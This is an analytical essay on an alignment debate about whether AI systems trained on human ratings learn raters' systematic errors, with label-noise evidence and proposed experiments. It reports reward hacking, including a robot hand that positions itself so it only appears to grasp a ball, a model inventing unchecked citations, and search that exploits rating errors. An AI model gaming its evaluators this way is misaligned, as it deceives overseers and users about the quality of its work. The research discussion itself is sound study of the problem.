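1. When people judge a system's answers, some of their mistakes follow a pattern.
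2. The most accurate prediction of their judgments therefore includes the mistakes.
3. A system that learns well enough from the judgments will learn to predict the mistakes too.
4. If the system then looks for whatever would get the highest rating, it will find cases where people wrongly give a high rating.

Tests with label noise mainly provide evidence about the third step. The human CIFAR labels support the first step, at least for small photographs, because the errors depend on what is in the picture and different workers make some of the same errors.

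The fourth step can turn a small error rate into a large one. Suppose raters mistakenly prefer a bad 1% of possible answers to all the others. A classifier that copied this error would lose only one percentage point of accuracy. But a system that generates 500 answers and chooses the one with the highest predicted rating would have a 99% chance of generating at least one of these bad answers, and would then choose a bad one. High accuracy in a label-noise test therefore does not by itself answer Yudkowsky's argument.

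### Davis's dialogue and the first replies

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (Davis, 2024) is a dialogue between Simplicia, who is fairly hopeful about current methods of training AI, and Doomimir, who expects them to end in disaster. Simplicia cites the finding by Rolnick and colleagues that a network can learn handwritten digits from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any wrong one. She asks why biased human ratings would lead to human extinction rather than a similarly small loss of performance.

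Doomimir insists that training will not work for "goodness" and says he has evidence, but a mail carrier rings the doorbell and the dialogue ends before Doomimir can present it. In the comments, a reader quoted Yudkowsky's passage about raters as the standard answer to Simplicia.

Davis responded with a distinction that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, drew in 2015. One kind of system predicts what label a person would give a video. Another learns to connect videos with descriptions roughly as a person's brain does. They differ on a video that shows only the words "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple". The first may predict that a person would take the money and answer "apple", while the second would not detect an apple. Davis argued that the details of training determine which kind a developer gets, and that reasoning about perfect learners cannot settle the question.

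John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied in the voice of Doomimir that the bribe is simple to work out, so any system with a humanlike sense of simplicity would learn to predict it. He gave a real example of a learned rating error, in which a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to hold itself between the camera and a ball so that it seemed to the human judges to be grasping the ball.

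Davis answered that the robot had learned everything from the feedback, whereas a language model first learns from a large body of text and feedback then changes it only a little. In one experiment on summarising text, researchers varied the penalty for moving away from the original model. As they relaxed it, the ratings predicted by a reward model kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries first rose and then fell. Davis took this as a sign that staying close to the original model helps.

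Wentworth objected that this experiment still used human ratings to measure quality, so it could not detect mistakes in those ratings. If raters reward answers with detailed citations but never check the citations, a model may learn to invent them, and further ratings from the same people will not reveal it. The objection is sound and applies to any label-noise test, because the experiment needs a source of truth that is better than the training labels. Wentworth noted that the experiments of Burns and colleagues meet this requirement, and the human CIFAR labels do too.

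### What the experiments on digits can show

The next commenter argued that the evidence favoured Simplicia. His mention of his own 2022 post on "diamond alignment" identifies him as Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher. Turner pointed out that Rolnick and colleagues found good accuracy even when the wrong labels favoured easily confused classes, and that larger students in weak-to-strong training kept improving with labels from the same supervisor. He later clarified that he disputed only that rater errors are an obvious cause of catastrophe, and that he expected labelling mistakes to cause some real problems.

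Wentworth replied that the digit experiments support Yudkowsky, if anything. Rolnick and colleagues had always kept the correct label at least as common as any wrong one. When the most common wrong label was as frequent as the correct one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. Yudkowsky is concerned with cases where raters choose the wrong answer most often, and the experiment suggests that the network will give the wrong answer in those cases. Wentworth added that he did not consider the experiment very relevant either way.

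Turner accepted that a network gives the majority label but denied that this confirms Yudkowsky's argument. A network's outputs mean only what people name them, so no learner could avoid the problem if most pictures of a one had the label "7". Turner also argued that labelling many, but not most, ones as sevens is itself a regular and easily described error. If networks learned such errors, test error should rise noticeably with the rate of mistakes, but it hardly did.

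In response, Wentworth suggested that if 20% of the images of a 1 are labelled "7", the network would give "7" a probability of about 20% for each new image of a 1. Its top answer would still be "1", so its accuracy would hardly change until the two labels were equally common. Scoring only the top answer therefore doesn't show that the network has learned how often the labels are wrong.

The measured accuracy fits this explanation well. With twenty uniformly noisy labels for every correct one, the true label makes up only about 14% of all labels for a digit, so a sampler would be right about 14% of the time. The measured accuracy was more than 90%. The network's top answers must therefore have been close to a majority-follower's, which would also give about 50% accuracy when two labels are tied. Both men's accounts predict steady accuracy below the tie, so Turner cannot use it as evidence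 that the network failed to learn the error pattern. But Wentworth cannot use accuracy alone to show that the network did learn it, because only the network's probabilities could settle the question.

Wentworth's explanation also fails for some fully trained networks. In the digit experiments, copies of the same image had conflicting labels, so no network could fit them all. Nakkiran and Bansal found that when each image has a single label and the network fits every label, the top answers themselves follow the label proportions. If 20% of the training images of 1s were labeled "7", such a network would classify about 20% of new images of 1s as 7s, and measuring its accuracy would immediately reveal the error.

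A later reply argued that accuracy falls sooner than Wentworth's account predicts. The top answer should stay right as long as the correct label is the most common, yet accuracy dropped steadily as the noise increased, and so did the share of cases with the right label among the top five answers. On ImageNet, with five noisy labels for each correct one, about a sixth of an image's labels are correct, and each particular wrong label accounts for fewer than one in a thousand. With unlimited data, a model that predicts the most common label would hardly be affected.

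Another commenter suggested that the network may not have had enough data to learn to ignore the noise. The bound by Zhu and colleagues makes this suggestion more precise. With $\alpha$ uniformly noisy examples for each correct one, the true label's lead shrinks to $1/(1+\alpha)$ of its former size, while the number of examples grows by a factor of $1+\alpha$. The bound is then the same as for a clean data set with

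$$\frac{n}{1+\alpha}$$

examples, where $n$ is the number of correct ones. Five noisy labels per correct one would be about as costly as discarding five sixths of the clean data.

The bound is too loose to predict a deep network's accuracy, but the results on digits follow the same relation quite closely. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels at $\alpha = 10$ and about 10,000 at $\alpha = 50$. Dividing these counts by $1+\alpha$ gives 182 and 196. A shortage of data therefore explains the early fall reasonably well, which means Wentworth's account is incomplete. But the fall also occurs under uniform noise, which has no error pattern to learn, so it is weak evidence of how networks respond to raters with consistent biases.

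### Copied errors and ordinary mistakes

The two sides also disagreed about how to read the results of Burns and colleagues. Wentworth made a rough estimate from their graphs for the language tasks:

- The supervisor is right on 60% of inputs. The student disagrees with it on about 10% of these, so the student is wrong on 6% of all inputs for reasons of its own.
- The supervisor is wrong on the other 40%. The student agrees with it on about 70% of these, so both are wrong on 28% of all inputs.

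The student is wrong 34% of the time, and Wentworth attributed 28 of those 34 percentage points to learning the supervisor's errors. He concluded that copied errors were already the main obstacle to better performance.

Turner replied that larger students agreed less often with the supervisor's mistakes. If more capable models were better at learning the regular errors in their labels, agreement should have risen with size.

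Another commenter pointed out that Wentworth's estimate counts every shared mistake as a copied one. Some questions are hard for both models, and the student might have got them wrong even after training on true labels. When the two models are about the same size, they make very similar mistakes whatever labels they train on. This criticism is correct, and researchers can measure its effect with a ceiling model, a copy of the student trained on true labels. If the ceiling model is right 80% of the time, it could share at most 20 of the 28 points of error with the supervisor, so the weak labels would account for at least 8. If it shared only 10 points, the weak labels would account for 18.

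The same criticism weakens Turner's argument. Larger models make fewer ordinary mistakes, so they would agree less often with the supervisor's errors even if they copied just as many. Falling agreement shows that copying has decreased only if the ceiling model's agreement has fallen by less.

The commenter who criticised Wentworth's estimate also thought the strongest reason to doubt the hopeful reading was in Appendix E of the same paper, where students copied errors heavily when the errors were easy to predict. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) gives this concern some support, reporting that strong models overfit their supervisors' wrong labels because they fit data so well. Filtering out the wrong labels can also lower the quality of the remaining questions, which leaves the student worse at hard ones.

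Another commenter, whose position fell between the two sides, argued that larger students would probably not become worse on most tasks if they had careful early stopping and feedback on each step of the work. But they would have to stop so early that their performance would level off. The outcome depends on how quickly models learn the task and the errors, and on how both speeds change with size. If the ability to learn errors grows faster at some point, larger models could do worse even with the best stopping point.

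### Experiments that would separate the views

The central disagreement is about scale. Yudkowsky's argument implies that a model which learns from human judgments better will also copy people's regular errors more closely. Turner's reading of the evidence is that larger models increasingly ignore such errors. To test this, an experimenter needs a measure of copying that leaves out ordinary mistakes:

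$$\text{excess copying} = P(\text{student repeats the error}) - P(\text{ceiling model makes the same error})$$

Both probabilities cover only test inputs on which the supervisor or rater is wrong.

The experiment would use pretrained models of several sizes and a group of inputs that all of them can recognise. The experimenter would give a particular wrong label to 30% of the group in one run, 60% in another and 100% in a third, and vary the number of training examples. Recording the probabilities as well as the top answers would show whether a model had learned an error that its accuracy did not reveal. The 60% run is the most informative because the wrong label is more common but there is still some evidence of the true one. Wentworth's side would be favoured if excess copying grows with model size and the amount of data, and Turner's if it shrinks with size even when data are plentiful.

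This design still uses artificial errors. A more realistic version could use the labels that Peterson and colleagues (2019) collected from crowd workers, about 51 for each CIFAR-10 test image. An experimenter could train one network on these labels and another on the true labels, then sort the test images by the share of people who chose a particular wrong class. If the first network had learned people's errors, it would give that class a higher probability than the second network would, and the difference should grow with that share. A third network, trained on synthetic errors with the same transition matrix, would show how much of the difference comes from the class alone.

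The test images on which most people are wrong would matter most, but there may be few of them. Zhu and colleagues estimate that at most 4% of CIFAR-10 images had a wrong label at least as likely as the true one, even in the worst of the human label sets. CIFAR-100 offers a larger group of 300 test images, which show pine trees, shrews and streetcars. Two groups of workers labelled the CIFAR-10 images, one for training and the other for test, so a weak result could also mean that the groups made different mistakes.

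None of these experiments covers the last step of Yudkowsky's argument, in which the system searches for highly rated actions. An experimenter could test this step by training a model to predict ratings with a known error, letting it choose the best of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 candidate answers, and measuring the true quality of its choice each time. If quality keeps rising, the error has little effect in that range. If quality rises and then falls, the search is finding answers that the model rates highly because of the error.

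The commenter who expected performance to level off proposed a related experiment with video games that contain exploitable faults. It involves training models of different sizes on a collection of these games and then on a new one. If exploiting the faults ultimately earns more reward, the commenter expects smarter models to end up playing the new game worse by the designer's standards, even with early stopping.
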